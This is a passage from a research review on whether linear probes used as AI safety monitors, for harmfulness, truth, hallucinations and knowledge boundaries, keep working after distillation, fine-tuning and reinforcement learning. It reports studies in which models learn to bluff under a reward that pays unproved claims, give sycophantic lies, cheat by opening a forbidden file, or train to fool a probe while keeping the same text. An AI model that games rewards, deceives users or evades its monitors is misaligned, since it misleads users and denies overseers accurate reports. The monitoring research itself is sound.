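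| Base model | AUROC on the base model | Base probe on the distilled model | Own probe on the distilled model | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 34.9° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 35.1° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 31.2° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 30.5° |

The last column gives the angle between the two models' difference-in-means directions, after Tsatsos put their hidden states on a common scale. Distillation rotated the direction by 30 to 35 degrees, yet the frozen probe's AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.010. Its AUROC was 0.006 to 0.033 lower than that of a probe trained on the distilled model itself, because the distilled models separated safe from unsafe prompts slightly better than their parents did. With so few prompts, the experiment can't rule out a larger loss, up to about 0.045 for the Qwen-Math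 model.

Instruction tuning rotated the direction by 17 to 34 degrees and changed the frozen probe's AUROC by −0.006 to +0.027. Across both kinds of descendant model, the size of the rotation did not predict the change in AUROC.

Distillation also rotates directions unrelated to harmfulness. Tsatsos built 38 control directions from labels such as whether a prompt started with "How" or was longer than the median. Distillation turned most of them about as much as the harmfulness direction, and it turned the prompt-length direction more in every family. If so many directions turn by about 30 degrees, a truth direction probably does too, although Tsatsos did not measure one.

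To check that the probes did more than recognise dangerous words, Tsatsos trained classifiers on the text alone. The best one, which used sequences of three to five characters, reached an AUROC of 0.728 on XSTest. The base models' probes beat it by 0.15 to 0.20. Their advantage was smaller on OR-Bench, a separate collection of toxic prompts and harmless ones that sound harmful. There the text classifier reached 0.640, while the probes ranged from 0.669 for Llama to 0.840.

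Distillation changed the probes' AUROC on OR-Bench by −0.015 to +0.042, so they still ranked prompts about as well there too. But with the cutoff kept at zero, the false alarm rate on harmless OR-Bench prompts rose from between 29 and 42 percent on the base models to between 38 and 68 percent on the distilled ones. Part of the signal that survived distillation therefore reflects how dangerous a prompt sounds.

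### Why a rotated direction can still work

In a simple model of the data, a rotation of 35 degrees only slightly reduces how well a probe separates the classes. Suppose the hidden states of safe and unsafe prompts form two round clouds with the same spread σ in every direction and centres d′σ apart. If a probe points from one centre to the other, its scores for each class follow a bell curve with spread σ, and the centres of the two curves are d′σ apart.

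The score of a random unsafe prompt minus that of a random safe one has a mean of d′σ and a spread of √2σ. AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive, so

AUROC = Φ(d′/√2),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

Now turn the probe by an angle θ. Only the part of the gap that runs along the probe's new direction still counts, which is d′σ cos θ. The spread of the scores stays at σ because the clouds are round. The turned probe therefore keeps a share cos θ of the separation:

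AUROC of the frozen probe = Φ(d′ cos θ/√2).

For the distilled Llama model, its own probe's AUROC of 0.930 corresponds to a d′ of 2.09. Multiplying by the cosine of 35.1 degrees, 0.818, reduces d′ to 1.71 and predicts an AUROC of 0.886. The measured value was 0.897. Small angles barely lower the AUROC because the cosine falls slowly at first. Starting from 0.93, the formula gives 0.92 after a turn of 17 degrees, 0.89 after 35, 0.75 after 63 and 0.50 after 90.

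On all four distilled models, the frozen probes kept more of the separation than the formula predicts. They kept 88 to 98 percent, averaged over the rounds of testing, while the formula predicted 82 to 86 percent from the angles. Tsatsos considers this finding exploratory because it rests on four models.

Suppose, for example, that two classes differ by 1 in the first number of the hidden state and not at all in the second, and post-training then adds a difference of 0.7 in the second. The line between the class averages turns by 35 degrees, but a frozen probe that reads only the first number gives the same scores as before. A probe trained on the updated model can also use the second number. If both numbers vary equally within each class, the frozen probe captures 82 percent of the separation now available, which matches the formula. If the second number varies much more than the first,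 it adds little, and the frozen probe captures nearly all of the separation.

So the plain angle is a poor guide, because it ignores how much the hidden states vary in each direction. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested a measure that takes this into account. For two probe directions a and b, they computed

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data. This is the same as the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test texts. When Ying and colleagues trained probes on one kind of truth and tested them on another, this measure explained 98 percent of the variation in AUROC, compared with 56 percent for the ordinary cosine. They tested it across topics within a model, but it should suit a comparison of a frozen probe with an own probe equally well.

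### Small updates that do more damage

DeepSeek's distillation used 800,000 samples, but much smaller updates have worsened probes' results on the same prompts. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) trained probes on XSTest and then fine-tuned the models to refuse harmful requests. On Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuning on 256 examples lowered the frozen probes' results by 8.1 points. Quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely, caused no comparable drop.

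The information a probe reads usually survives model updates. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026), frozen probes deteriorated after fine-tuning, but probes retrained on the updated models recovered most of the lost performance. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026), the classes also stayed separable, but the frozen cutoff failed.

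The subject of a fine-tuning update may matter more than the number of examples. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, fine-tuning on privacy did the most damage to probes that detect private information. Training on a probe's subject doesn't always damage the probe, though, since safety fine-tuning left a probe for refusals fairly stable. If the privacy result extends to truth, training a model to admit ignorance could disturb a hallucination probe more than training it on mathematics. Developers who reduce hallucinations this way would then have particular reason to recheck an old probe.

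### Reinforcement learning changes fewer weights

Reinforcement learning seems to change a model less than supervised fine-tuning does. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared public models before and after reinforcement learning and found that 68.5 to 96.0 percent of the weights had stayed the same, with 86.0 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6 to 15 percent unchanged.

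These figures depend on what counts as a change. Developers usually store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with two or three significant digits. A weight just above 1 can change only in steps of about 0.008, so smaller adjustments are lost to rounding. Mukherjee and colleagues also ignored any difference of up to 0.00001. That threshold hides real changes of one or two steps in a weight of 0.0005, where each step is about 0.000004.

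Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, replaced the fixed tolerance with one that scales with the size of the weight. They found that reinforcement learning left 36 to 92 percent of weights unchanged, lower than under the fixed tolerance, but the contrast with imitation remained.

| Starting model | Resulting model | Training | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Imitation | 2.8% |
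| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepScaleR-1.5B | RLVR, mathematics | 53.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | ProRL v2 | RLVR, mixed tasks | 36.3% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT | Imitation | 0.6% |
| Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT | Klear-Reasoner-8B | RLVR | 69.5% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | UniReason-14B-SFT | Imitation | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | UniReason-14B-RL | RLVR, mathematics | 68.3% |

Part of the contrast comes from rounding. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate enough that the weight changes were no longer rounded away, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. But they found that reinforcement learning rotated the main directions of the weight matrices less than supervised fine-tuning did, which is a better reason than sparsity to expect a probe's direction to survive. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) confirms that RLVR changes fewer weights than supervised fine-tuning at bfloat16 precision.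 It reports that most of the changes are in the intermediate layers, where probes often read, while Mukherjee and colleagues found them spread fairly evenly across layers.

Changing a small share of the weights can still have a large effect. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the 14 percent of weights that changed amount to about 94 billion. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the changes had nearly full rank in the four models they checked. This means the changes were not confined to a few directions and could in principle move the hidden states almost anywhere. We would have to measure the hidden states to know whether they moved.

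Reinforcement learning alone hardly changed the direction in the models that researchers have checked most directly. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos tested models that other researchers had trained this way from the same base models used in the main study. On XSTest, their hidden states had an average cosine of at least 0.9998 with those of the base models, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 for the distilled models. The harmfulness direction had a cosine of at least 0.999 with the original, and the frozen probe's AUROC changed by at most 0.002. Tsatsos left these models out of the main study because they had changed too little to test whether a probe still works after a model changes. The results show that reinforcement learning can leave a model's representation of a prompt almost unchanged, though longer or more varied training might change it more.

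*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compares probe directions across the training stages of the Olmo models. The probes detect whether a model represents its prompt as a test. The base model's direction had a cosine of 0.72 with the later ones at 7 billion parameters (an angle of 44 degrees) and 0.83 at 32 billion (34 degrees). But the directions after supervised fine-tuning, after preference training and in the final Think model had cosines of at least 0.998 with one another (less than 4 degrees). Almost all of the change had therefore happened by the end of supervised fine-tuning, before preference training and reinforcement learning.

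*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) supports this order of events with a different property, information the model has to track in its prompt. On OLMo-2-7B, the accuracy of a probe fitted to each checkpoint rose from 0.787 to 0.953 with supervised fine-tuning, then levelled off through preference training and RLVR. In a separate Olmo 3 model, 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code reduced correct recall of this information from 59 to 51 percent, while the accuracy of a refitted probe showed no clear trend. The Olmo 3 result shows that a model's answers can get worse while the information stays readable, but not whether the old direction still worked, because the probe was refitted.

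*Honesty Is a Race* reports an AUROC of about 0.90 to 0.99 for a frozen probe after reinforcement learning, but the probe distinguishes solvable from unsolvable problems rather than true from false claims.

### A result that points the other way

*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) reports a far larger change after reinforcement learning. The study compared a Qwen3-0.6B model with a public version trained on school mathematics with GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The probes separated 200 mathematics problems from 200 trivia questions. Averaged over the 28 layers, the cosine between the directions before and after training was 0.453 for difference-in-means probes and 0.445 for logistic-regression probes, an angle of about 63 degrees. Yet a probe trained on each model had an AUROC of 1.00 on that model.

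Nabi fitted new probes on each model and never applied the old ones to the new model, so this doesn't show that a frozen probe would fail. If the new model's own probe has a true AUROC of 0.999, the formula for round clouds implies that a frozen probe would score about 0.92 at a cosine of 0.453. It would score about 0.70 at a cosine of 0.17, the value at the layer where the directions differed most. Hidden states don't form round clouds, so the real results could be better or worse. Nabi saved the hidden states of both models, so testing the old probes on the new model would need only a few more lines of code.

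The change is surprisingly large. The average cosine between the two models' hidden states for the same question was about 0.76, and 0.49 at the last layer. By this measure, the GRPO model had moved further from its starting point than any of the distilled models in Tsatsos's preliminary run. But according to the *Model Card for Qwen3-0.6B-GRPO-GSM8K-Think-Liger*, the trained model's accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics test rose only from 56.33 to 60.65 percent. This mismatch raises the question of whether the GRPO model was really trained from the model it was compared with, although hidden states can change a lot without a large change in accuracy.

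The model card and the listing *Qwen3 0.6B GRPO GSM8K Think* (2025) both list the parent as Qwen/Qwen3-0.6B. Alibaba uses that name for the finished, distilled model and calls the pretrained one Qwen3-0.6B-Base. Nabi describes the starting point only as a "custom Qwen3-0.6B base implementation". If that means the pretrained weights, the comparison includes the effects of distillation as well as reinforcement learning. Custom code could also compute different hidden states from the same weights.

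Open Post-Training System's *Qwen3-0.6B RLVR-GRPO*, a model card from Nabi's software project, lists Qwen/Qwen3-0.6B as the "base model". This makes it more likely that Nabi used the right parent model, but doesn't confirm it, because the card describes a different trained model.

Even with the right parent model, we could learn little about truth from the result. A classifier that used only word frequencies separated the two groups of questions with an AUROC of 0.991, so the probe may mainly detect the vocabulary of mathematics. Nabi acknowledges this limit and notes that the study has no control directions, so we can't tell whether the whole space of hidden states turned or only this direction. The study is a reason not to assume that a direction stays fixed, but it doesn't outweigh evidence from frozen probes.

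### Different kinds of falsehood can drift apart

After post-training, a truth probe can stay accurate on simple statements but work on fewer kinds of falsehood. Ying and colleagues trained probes on factual, logical, fictional and definitional statements, then tested them on sycophantic lies, in which a model drops its original answer for one that a supposed expert user prefers. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.74 on these lies with Llama base models, but with the corresponding Instruct models they reached 0.62 at 70 billion parameters and 0.59 at 8 billion.

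The decline in these probes shows that post-training moved sycophantic lies away from the other kinds of falsehood. It doesn't measure how badly a frozen probe would fail, because each model had its own probes. Ying and colleagues could still train a single probe that worked well on every kind, so the narrower probes' weakness came from their training data. They did not test reasoning models, but a similar problem could arise when a user insists on a false detail about somebody's life. A probe trained only on plain statements might miss the resulting error.

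Some of the internal structure related to truth stays in place within a family of models. In *The Truth Stays in the Family*, Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026) fitted probes on the outputs of all of a model's attention heads, the units in each layer that carry information between tokens. They scored each head by how accurately its probe distinguished truthful answers from hallucinated ones when the model had a text or image to consult. The heads' scores correlated at 0.77 to 0.98 between base models and descendants that could also process images. When the researchers used different data for each model, the correlations within the Vicuna family were 0.51 to 0.64. Between Vicuna and the unrelated Mistral-7B, they were only 0.04 to 0.08.

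Choi and colleagues attribute this to small weight changes. The attention weights differed by an average of about 0.03 within the Vicuna family and 1.01 between unrelated models. They also say the changes were concentrated in early layers, while 80 percent of the best 20 heads in one descendant were in layers 10 to 31. But those are 22 of the model's 32 layers, so about 69 percent of the heads would fall there by chance. The study shows which heads carry the information, but it does not show whether the information's direction within each head stayed the same. Its task also required staying faithful to a source rather than recalling facts from memory.

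Layer choice may matter more in reasoning models. *Hyperbolic Geometry of Reasoning* reports that ordinary probes for the hierarchical structure of formal logic reasoning worked in the early layers of DeepSeek-R1 but did much worse at the last layer. Qwen2.5 showed no such decline, though neither model was derived from the other. Tsatsos found no comparable decline on harmful requests. When he applied a base model's difference-in-means probe to the distilled models at every layer, the largest loss of AUROC was 0.030, at layer 24 of the Llama model. A researcher who transfers a truth probe would be wise to check several layers, especially if the original probe reads the last one.

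There is also some direct evidence that post-training makes truth easier for probes to read. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), truth probes fitted on post-trained Olmo 3 models made fewer errors than probes fitted on the base model, whatever the number of training labels. At 32 billion parameters, the final model was the Think version, a reasoning model. So if a frozen truth probe fails on that model, it is probably because the direction or cutoff moved, not because the model lost the information.

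A researcher can also avoid the problem by never reading the trained model's hidden states. In *Drop the Act* (2026), the model in training writes its reasoning, and an unchanged copy of the base model reads the same text. The probe reads the copy's hidden states, so its direction can't go out of date. That probe detects reasoning steps that are only for show, but the same arrangement could be used for hallucinations. The arrangement requires a second model in memory, and the text may still be unlike anything in the probe's training data. Because the probe reads the base model's representation of a claim, it may catch an invented birthplace when both models have equally little information about the person, but it may wrongly flag a true one that only the reasoning model could recall.

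## When the scores still rank answers but the cutoff fails

Reinforcement learning can make a probe's cutoff useless even when its direction remains usable. The clearest example is *Honesty Is a Race*, in which Nathaniel Bottman and Alexei Oblomkov trained small models with a scheme that rewarded one kind of claim even without proof. Ten of the models came to make that claim almost every time, whether or not it was true. In all ten, a probe fitted before this training still ranked true cases above false ones, but its old cutoff let most of the false ones pass.

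### A reward that pays for bluffing

In each problem, the model received some facts, some rules and a goal, and had to decide whether the goal follows. Suppose p1 and p2 are facts, p3 follows from p1 and p2 together, and p4 follows from p3. Then the goal, p4, is derivable. If the last rule requires p6 instead of p3, and nothing yields p6, the goal is underivable. Bottman and Oblomkov made every underivable problem by changing one item in one rule of a derivable problem, so the two kinds matched in length and number of rules. They wrote the problems in a simple form of Datalog, a logic programming language.

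The model could support the answer DERIVABLE with a proof, and UNDERIVABLE with a complete list of what does follow. A program checked this evidence and assigned a reward.

| Answer | Evidence | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| DERIVABLE | Valid proof | 1 |
| DERIVABLE | No valid proof | b |
| UNDERIVABLE | Valid list | r |
| UNDERIVABLE | Invalid list | 0 |

Bottman and Oblomkov chose to give unproved claims of DERIVABLE a reward of b instead of nothing. They did this to imitate a common situation in programming, where a failed test proves that code is wrong but passing tests never prove it right. Rewarding the verdict "this code is correct" will therefore also reward some false verdicts.

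On an underivable problem, DERIVABLE is a bluff that always earns b. An honest attempt earns r only if the list is valid, which happens with probability p. For the main model, a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, p was 0.77 before reinforcement learning. The algorithm compared each answer's reward with the average of its group, as in DeepSeek's formula but without dividing by the standard deviation. If k of the n answers in a group are bluffs, the expected advantages are

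A_bluff = ((n − k)/n) · (b − pr)

A_attempt = (k/n) · (pr − b).

Training therefore favours honest attempts when the ratio pr/b is above 1 and bluffs when it is below 1. For example, with b = 0.6 and r = 0.466, an attempt receives an average reward of 0.36, and the ratio is 0.60. In a group of four bluffs and four attempts, the average reward is 0.48, so a bluff has an advantage of 0.12 and an attempt has an average advantage of −0.12. In the run with these values, the model answered 59 percent of underivable problems honestly after 20 steps and none after 40. At a ratio of 2, the share stayed at 98 percent or higher. Bottman and Oblomkov count a final share of 20 percent or less as a collapse, and no run with a ratio above 1 collapsed, including in their tests on computer code and school mathematics.

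The rule of thumb ignores the derivable problems, where DERIVABLE is the right answer. Training encourages it there, and the effect spills over to the underivable ones. The fuller condition for a training step to increase honesty is

p̃r/b > 1 + κ,

where κ measures the spillover and p̃ is the current success rate, weighted towards problems on which the model still gives both answers. The spillover is large at first and fades within about 20 steps, so runs just above a ratio of 1 became less honest before they recovered.

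The success rate can also improve during training. All four runs that started at a ratio of 0.95 recovered because their success rate rose from 0.77 to about 0.87, which lifted the ratio above 1. In four control runs, the program ignored the evidence for UNDERIVABLE and awarded r at random, with the same average at the start. This gave the model no incentive to improve its lists, and all four runs collapsed.

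### What happened to the probe

The probe was a logistic regression on the hidden state of the last prompt token, just before the model gave its verdict. Bottman and Oblomkov fitted it on the original model, before reinforcement learning, using 70 percent of 800 problems, and tested it on the rest. A positive score meant derivable. Using only the original model, they chose layer 27, where the probe was 99 percent accurate. They then applied the probe unchanged to the trained models. The table lists seven of the runs, from least to most honest.

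| pr/b and reward | Honest on underivable problems | Own probe, accuracy | Frozen probe, accuracy with old cutoff | Frozen probe, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40, checked | 0% | 97.5% | 50.8% | 0.916 |
| 0.80, checked | 0% | 97.5% | 64.2% | 0.976 |
| 0.95, random | 1% | 97.9% | 72.5% | 0.987 |
| 0.93, checked | 35% | 98.3% | 87.1% | 0.999 |
| 0.95, checked | 68% | 97.9% | 91.2% | 0.998 |
| 1.07, checked | 96% | 99.2% | 97.1% | 1.000 |
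| 3.00, checked | 100% | 99.6% | 99.2% | 1.000 |

Across all ten collapsed models, the frozen probe's AUROC was 0.92 to 0.99. But with its old cutoff, it classified 55 to 98 percent of the underivable problems as derivable, and its overall accuracy was 51 to 73 percent. A new probe fitted to each model reached 97.5 to 98.8 percent accuracy, so the models still encoded which problems were derivable. In the runs that ended honest, including those that had fallen and then recovered, the frozen probe was 91 to 99.6 percent accurate with the old cutoff.

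The underivable problems' scores had risen. They averaged between −18 and −9 in the honest runs and between +2 and +13 in the collapsed ones, which is above the cutoff of zero but still below the derivable problems, at +22 to +27. A cutoff of 17 would have fallen between the two averages in all ten collapsed models, but someone who didn't know which problems were underivable would have had no obvious reason to choose it from the scores alone.

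The pattern was the same on harder problems, with proofs three levels deep, although the probe started out less accurate, at 90 percent. In the six collapsed models, its AUROC was 0.90 to 0.95, but its accuracy with the old cutoff was 51 to 66 percent.

Bottman and Oblomkov conclude that a collapsed model still represents the truth but no longer reports it. However, the original model answered 99 percent of underivable problems honestly, so "the goal is derivable" and "the model is about to answer DERIVABLE" were almost the same label in the probe's training data, and the probe's direction may have mixed the two. This would explain why the scores of underivable problems rose when the model began answering DERIVABLE to them. The surviving ranking could come from a separate representation of the truth, or from the model still being slightly less likely to answer DERIVABLE when that answer is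 false. Either signal would help detect errors, but if the probe partly measures the upcoming answer, its scores will shift whenever training changes how readily the model answers DERIVABLE.

### How a shift defeats a cutoff

Suppose the scores of true and false claims follow two bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1. True claims average +1.5, false claims average −1.5, and the cutoff is zero, halfway between them. The averages are three standard deviations apart, so the AUROC is Φ(3/√2), or 0.98. If training then adds 2 to every score, the AUROC stays the same, but false claims now average +0.5 and 69 percent of them score above the cutoff.

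| Change | False claims that pass | True claims flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 7% | 0.98 |
| All scores rise by 2 | 69% | 0.02% | 0.98 |
| All scores fall by 2 | 0.02% | 69% | 0.98 |
| Only false claims rise by 2 | 69% | 7% | 0.76 |

A downward shift causes false alarms instead. Tsatsos's harmfulness probes had a milder version of this problem after distillation. They ranked prompts about as well as before but flagged more harmless ones.

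In the first three rows, a new cutoff halfway between the two groups brings both error rates to 7 percent. In the last row, the groups are closer together, and even the best cutoff leaves 31 percent of each on the wrong side. The collapsed Datalog models lie between these cases. If their scores followed bell curves of equal width, AUROCs of 0.916 and 0.987 would correspond to gaps of about 2.0 and 3.1 standard deviations, and the best cutoff would classify about 84 and 94 percent of problems correctly. That is far better than the 51 and 73 percent with the old cutoff, but below the 97.5 percent or more that a new probe achieved. By this estimate, most of the lost accuracy came from the cutoff and the rest from the probe's direction.

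The choice of layer also mattered. At layer 25, two layers earlier, the frozen probe's AUROC was at least 0.99 in all ten collapsed models. But a researcher would need labelled examples from the trained models to discover that layer 25 works better, and could use them to fit a new probe instead.

### When the error rate changes

A cutoff can also become unsuitable when the scores of true and false answers have not moved at all, because training has changed how many answers are false. Let π be the share of answers that are wrong, d the share of wrong answers that the probe flags, and f the share of right answers it flags by mistake. The precision, which is the share of warnings that are justified, is

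precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

On PersonQA, about 25 percent of o1's attempted answers and about 57 percent of o4-mini's were wrong. If a probe detected 80 percent of wrong answers and raised false alarms on 10 percent of right ones for both models, its precision would be 73 percent on o1 and 91 percent on o4-mini.

Warnings on o4-mini would be more reliable, but unflagged answers would be less reliable. The share of unflagged answers that are wrong is π(1 − d) / (π(1 − d) + (1 − π)(1 − f)), which rises from 7 percent for the first model to 23 percent for o4-mini. A user who had learned to trust the first model's unflagged answers would be wrong about three times as often with o4-mini. For a model with few errors, warnings would be less reliable and unflagged answers more reliable. Gemini 4 Carbon's results on AA-Omniscience imply that about 8 percent of its attempted answers were wrong.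 At that rate, only about 40 percent of the same probe's warnings would be justified.

The probabilities that a logistic-regression probe produces also depend on the error rate in its training data. If only the error rate changes, from π to π′, there is an exact correction:

new odds of an error = old odds × [π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)].

An increase in the error rate from 25 to 57 percent multiplies the odds of error by about 4, so an answer that the probe gave a 30 percent chance of being wrong should now get 63 percent. A developer who wants a warning whenever an error is more likely than not would have to lower the cutoff. Reasoning training probably also changes the kinds of error the model makes, which could change the detection rate d. The formula alone would then not be enough.

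### A hallucination probe after reinforcement learning

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, applied frozen hallucination probes to a model trained by reinforcement learning. Their subjects included biographies, where invented details are a very different problem from errors in logic problems. They started from Google's Gemma 3 12B, an instruct model, and collected about 77,000 long answers on subjects including history, law and medicine. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted almost 5 million factual claims and checked them by web search. It labeled 65 percent as supported and 23 percent as unsupported, and left the rest undecided.

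Using these labels, the team trained one probe to find claims in the text and a second to estimate whether each claim was false. The second probe reached an AUROC of 0.94 on new answers from the original model. When the second probe flagged a claim, the model had to maintain, retract or correct it. Two more probes scored the retractions and corrections, and these scores made up the main part of the reward.

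After 360 training steps, the model's own answers contained 10 percent fewer hallucinations. The whole system, which inserted corrections into the text and chose the best of 32 attempts at each, reduced them by 58 percent.

Prasad and colleagues then ran the detection probes on the trained model's hidden states, with a cutoff of 0.7 that they had not tuned for this test. When the corrections stayed outside the text, 88 percent of the flagged claims were false, and the system flagged 61 percent of all false claims. With the corrections inserted, the figures were 85 and 56 percent. If about a quarter of the claims were false, a precision of 88 percent implies that the system flagged only about 3 percent of true ones. For choosing between corrections, the probes that had supplied the reward also worked about as well on the trained model's hidden states as on the original's.

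So the cutoff remained usable, with many misses and few false alarms. We would need the same two figures for the original model to know how far the cutoff had drifted. The model had also changed much less than the collapsed Datalog models, since its benchmark scores barely moved and it made as many claims as before.

This is the closest we have to the missing experiment on reasoning models. About a quarter of the test prompts asked for biographies, but the precision and recall figures combine them with medical, legal and citation questions. Gemma 3 doesn't write a long thinking trace, and its reward came from hallucination probes rather than a program that grades mathematics or code.

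### Whether training acts on the probe

Using a probe in training might seem bound to ruin it, but the result depends on how the score enters the training. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, penalised models when a probe detected an unwanted property. The gradient of such a penalty can have two parts:

∇E[penalty] = E[penalty × ∇log P(text)] + E[∇penalty for the same text].

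The first part changes which texts the model writes. The second changes the hidden states for a given text, so training can lower the penalty without changing the text.

In one experiment, a Qwen model solved number puzzles and could cheat by opening a forbidden file. The original probe for this cheating had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two classes) of 0.98. That fell to 0.57 when training used both parts of the gradient, and to 0.87 to 0.90 when training used only the first part. New probes reached 0.97 to 0.98 in every case.

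Harmfulness probes gave a similar result. On a Mistral model trained for 400 steps with both parts, the old probe's AUROC fell to 0.30. It usually ranked harmful answers below safe ones, so changing the cutoff could not fix it. When the penalty worked only through the choice of text, the AUROC was 0.87 at the start and 0.84 after the main training runs, even though the difference-in-means direction had rotated by about 50 degrees.

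Ordinary RLVR doesn't use a probe's score, so it doesn't directly reward a model for hiding information from the probe. This makes a complete loss of the signal less likely, but the cutoff can still fail. Bottman and Oblomkov's cutoff failed even though their reward didn't include the probe.

Fel and colleagues distinguish five levels of monitoring, from reusing the old probe, through refitting a linear one, to using a different model. None of their tests concerns hallucination, but the distinction is useful for any probe. Setting a new cutoff on the old direction would fall between their first two levels, and the Datalog results are a reason to try it before refitting.

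Supervised fine-tuning can also create a mismatch between a model's internal representations and its answers. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, after which the model was much less likely to answer "I don't know". Probes trained on the original model to separate answerable from unanswerable questions kept a high AUROC on the fine-tuned one. The model regained its ability to answer "I don't know" after only 60 steps of further training.

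In another test, Shi and colleagues restored selected neurons to their original values and adjusted them to fit the rest of the model. This widened the gap between the model's refusal rates on questions about non-existent concepts and on comparable answerable questions from 14 to 36 percentage points. The frozen probes are stronger evidence that the information survived fine-tuning, because restoring old weights could bring back something that fine-tuning had removed. But a high AUROC doesn't show that the old cutoff would still trigger warnings at the right times.

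### Setting a new cutoff

To recalibrate a probe, a researcher runs the old probe on a sample of the new model's answers, labelled right or wrong, then tries different cutoffs and keeps the best. The model and the probe's direction stay the same. *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs* (2026) applies this procedure to eye images, using 48 to 102 labelled images from each new dataset and choosing the cutoff with the highest Youden's J, the detection rate minus the false alarm rate.

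A sample of that size sets the cutoff only roughly. Suppose the researcher wants to flag 10 percent of true answers. With 100 true answers, the standard error of the false alarm rate is √(0.1 × 0.9/100), or 3 percentage points, so the real rate could easily be from 4 to 16 percent. Halving the standard error takes 400 true answers. If 57 percent of the model's answers are wrong, the researcher has to grade about 930 answers to find 400 true ones.

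The sample should also resemble the questions people will use the probe on. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) found that the best cutoff for classifiers that detect malicious prompts varied from 0.01 to 0.73 between datasets. A cutoff set on general trivia may therefore be wrong for questions about people, even on the same model.

Recalibrating without labels would take much less work, for instance by moving the cutoff until the probe flags as many answers as before. But without labels, there is no way to tell whether the scores have shifted or the error rate has changed. In the bell-curve example, the average score is 0.75 when a quarter of the claims are false and −0.21 when 57 percent are. The average would also be −0.21 if training had instead lowered every score by 0.96 and left the error rate alone. The old cutoff would still separate true from false claims as before if only the error rate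 had changed, but after the shift it would flag about 29 percent of true claims instead of 7.

In credit scoring, *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) reports that recalibration removed about 64 to 93 percent of the calibration error, but only with labels from the new setting. The paper therefore treats the result as a diagnosis rather than a correction a lender could use in advance.

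A partial solution for language models is to run a fixed set of statements, already known to be true or false, through each new model. This would catch a general shift in the scores without any new grading. It might miss a shift that affects only claims the model writes itself.

### From logic problems to questions about people

Datalog is easier for a probe than biography in one respect, because each problem contains everything needed to solve it. A model that bluffs about whether p4 is derivable can still have worked out the answer. But if a model invents the birthplace of an obscure person, it may have nothing to recall, and then a probe can detect at most that it is guessing from its hidden states. The ranking survives in Datalog, but we can't tell from that whether a signal of guessing would survive too.

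The incentives also differ. In Datalog a false verdict always earned b, so training acted directly on the distinction the probe had learned to detect. Ordinary RLVR usually doesn't grade biographical claims, so any effect on them is indirect and could be much weaker. The Datalog shift also involved a single word that the model could use on every problem. Invented birthplaces and dates have no word in common, so their scores may not all move together.

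The choice between answering and saying "I don't know" is more like the Datalog verdict, because it comes up on every question about a person. Reasoning training often changes this choice, as shown by the drop in unanswered questions afterward. A knowledge-boundary probe that reads the end of the question is the kind most likely to need a new cutoff, because it partly detects whether the model is about to decline. However, the Datalog models gave their verdict at the start of the answer, right after the token that the probe read. A reasoning model makes its choice only after writing its thinking trace, and the trace may change whether it can answer at all.

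## How thinking changes which questions a model can answer

A knowledge-boundary probe can make wrong predictions on a reasoning model even if its direction and cutoff both remain valid after reinforcement learning. The probe was trained on labels showing which questions a model gets right when it answers immediately. Letting the model think first changes the result on about one trivia question in six, so the labels for those questions are out of date.

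### Where the labels come from

An, Lou and colleagues (2026) followed the usual procedure in *Purging the Gray Zone*. They had a model answer 10,000 questions from TriviaQA, graded the answers, and used the grades as labels to fit a probe on the last token of each question. These labels are the probe's only information about what the model went on to write.

Lucky guesses and badly formatted answers make these labels noisy. When An and colleagues plotted the hidden states, known and unknown questions overlapped near the probe's cutoff and separated cleanly farther away. When teaching models to reply "I don't know", they therefore trained only on the 25 percent of questions farthest from the cutoff. On TriviaQA, Llama3-8B-Instruct trained this way scored 77.1 out of 100 for reliability, which combines helpfulness and truthfulness, versus 74.4 with a standard method that skips the filtering.

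Sampling ten answers and keeping only the questions that a model always gets right or always gets wrong also reduces the noise. But ten direct answers still show only what the model can do without thinking. New labels for a reasoning model take much more compute, because a Qwen3 model writes about 1,100 tokens per TriviaQA question when it thinks. Relabelling 10,000 questions with one answer each would take about 11 million tokens, so researchers may be tempted to reuse the old labels.

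### The same model with and without thinking

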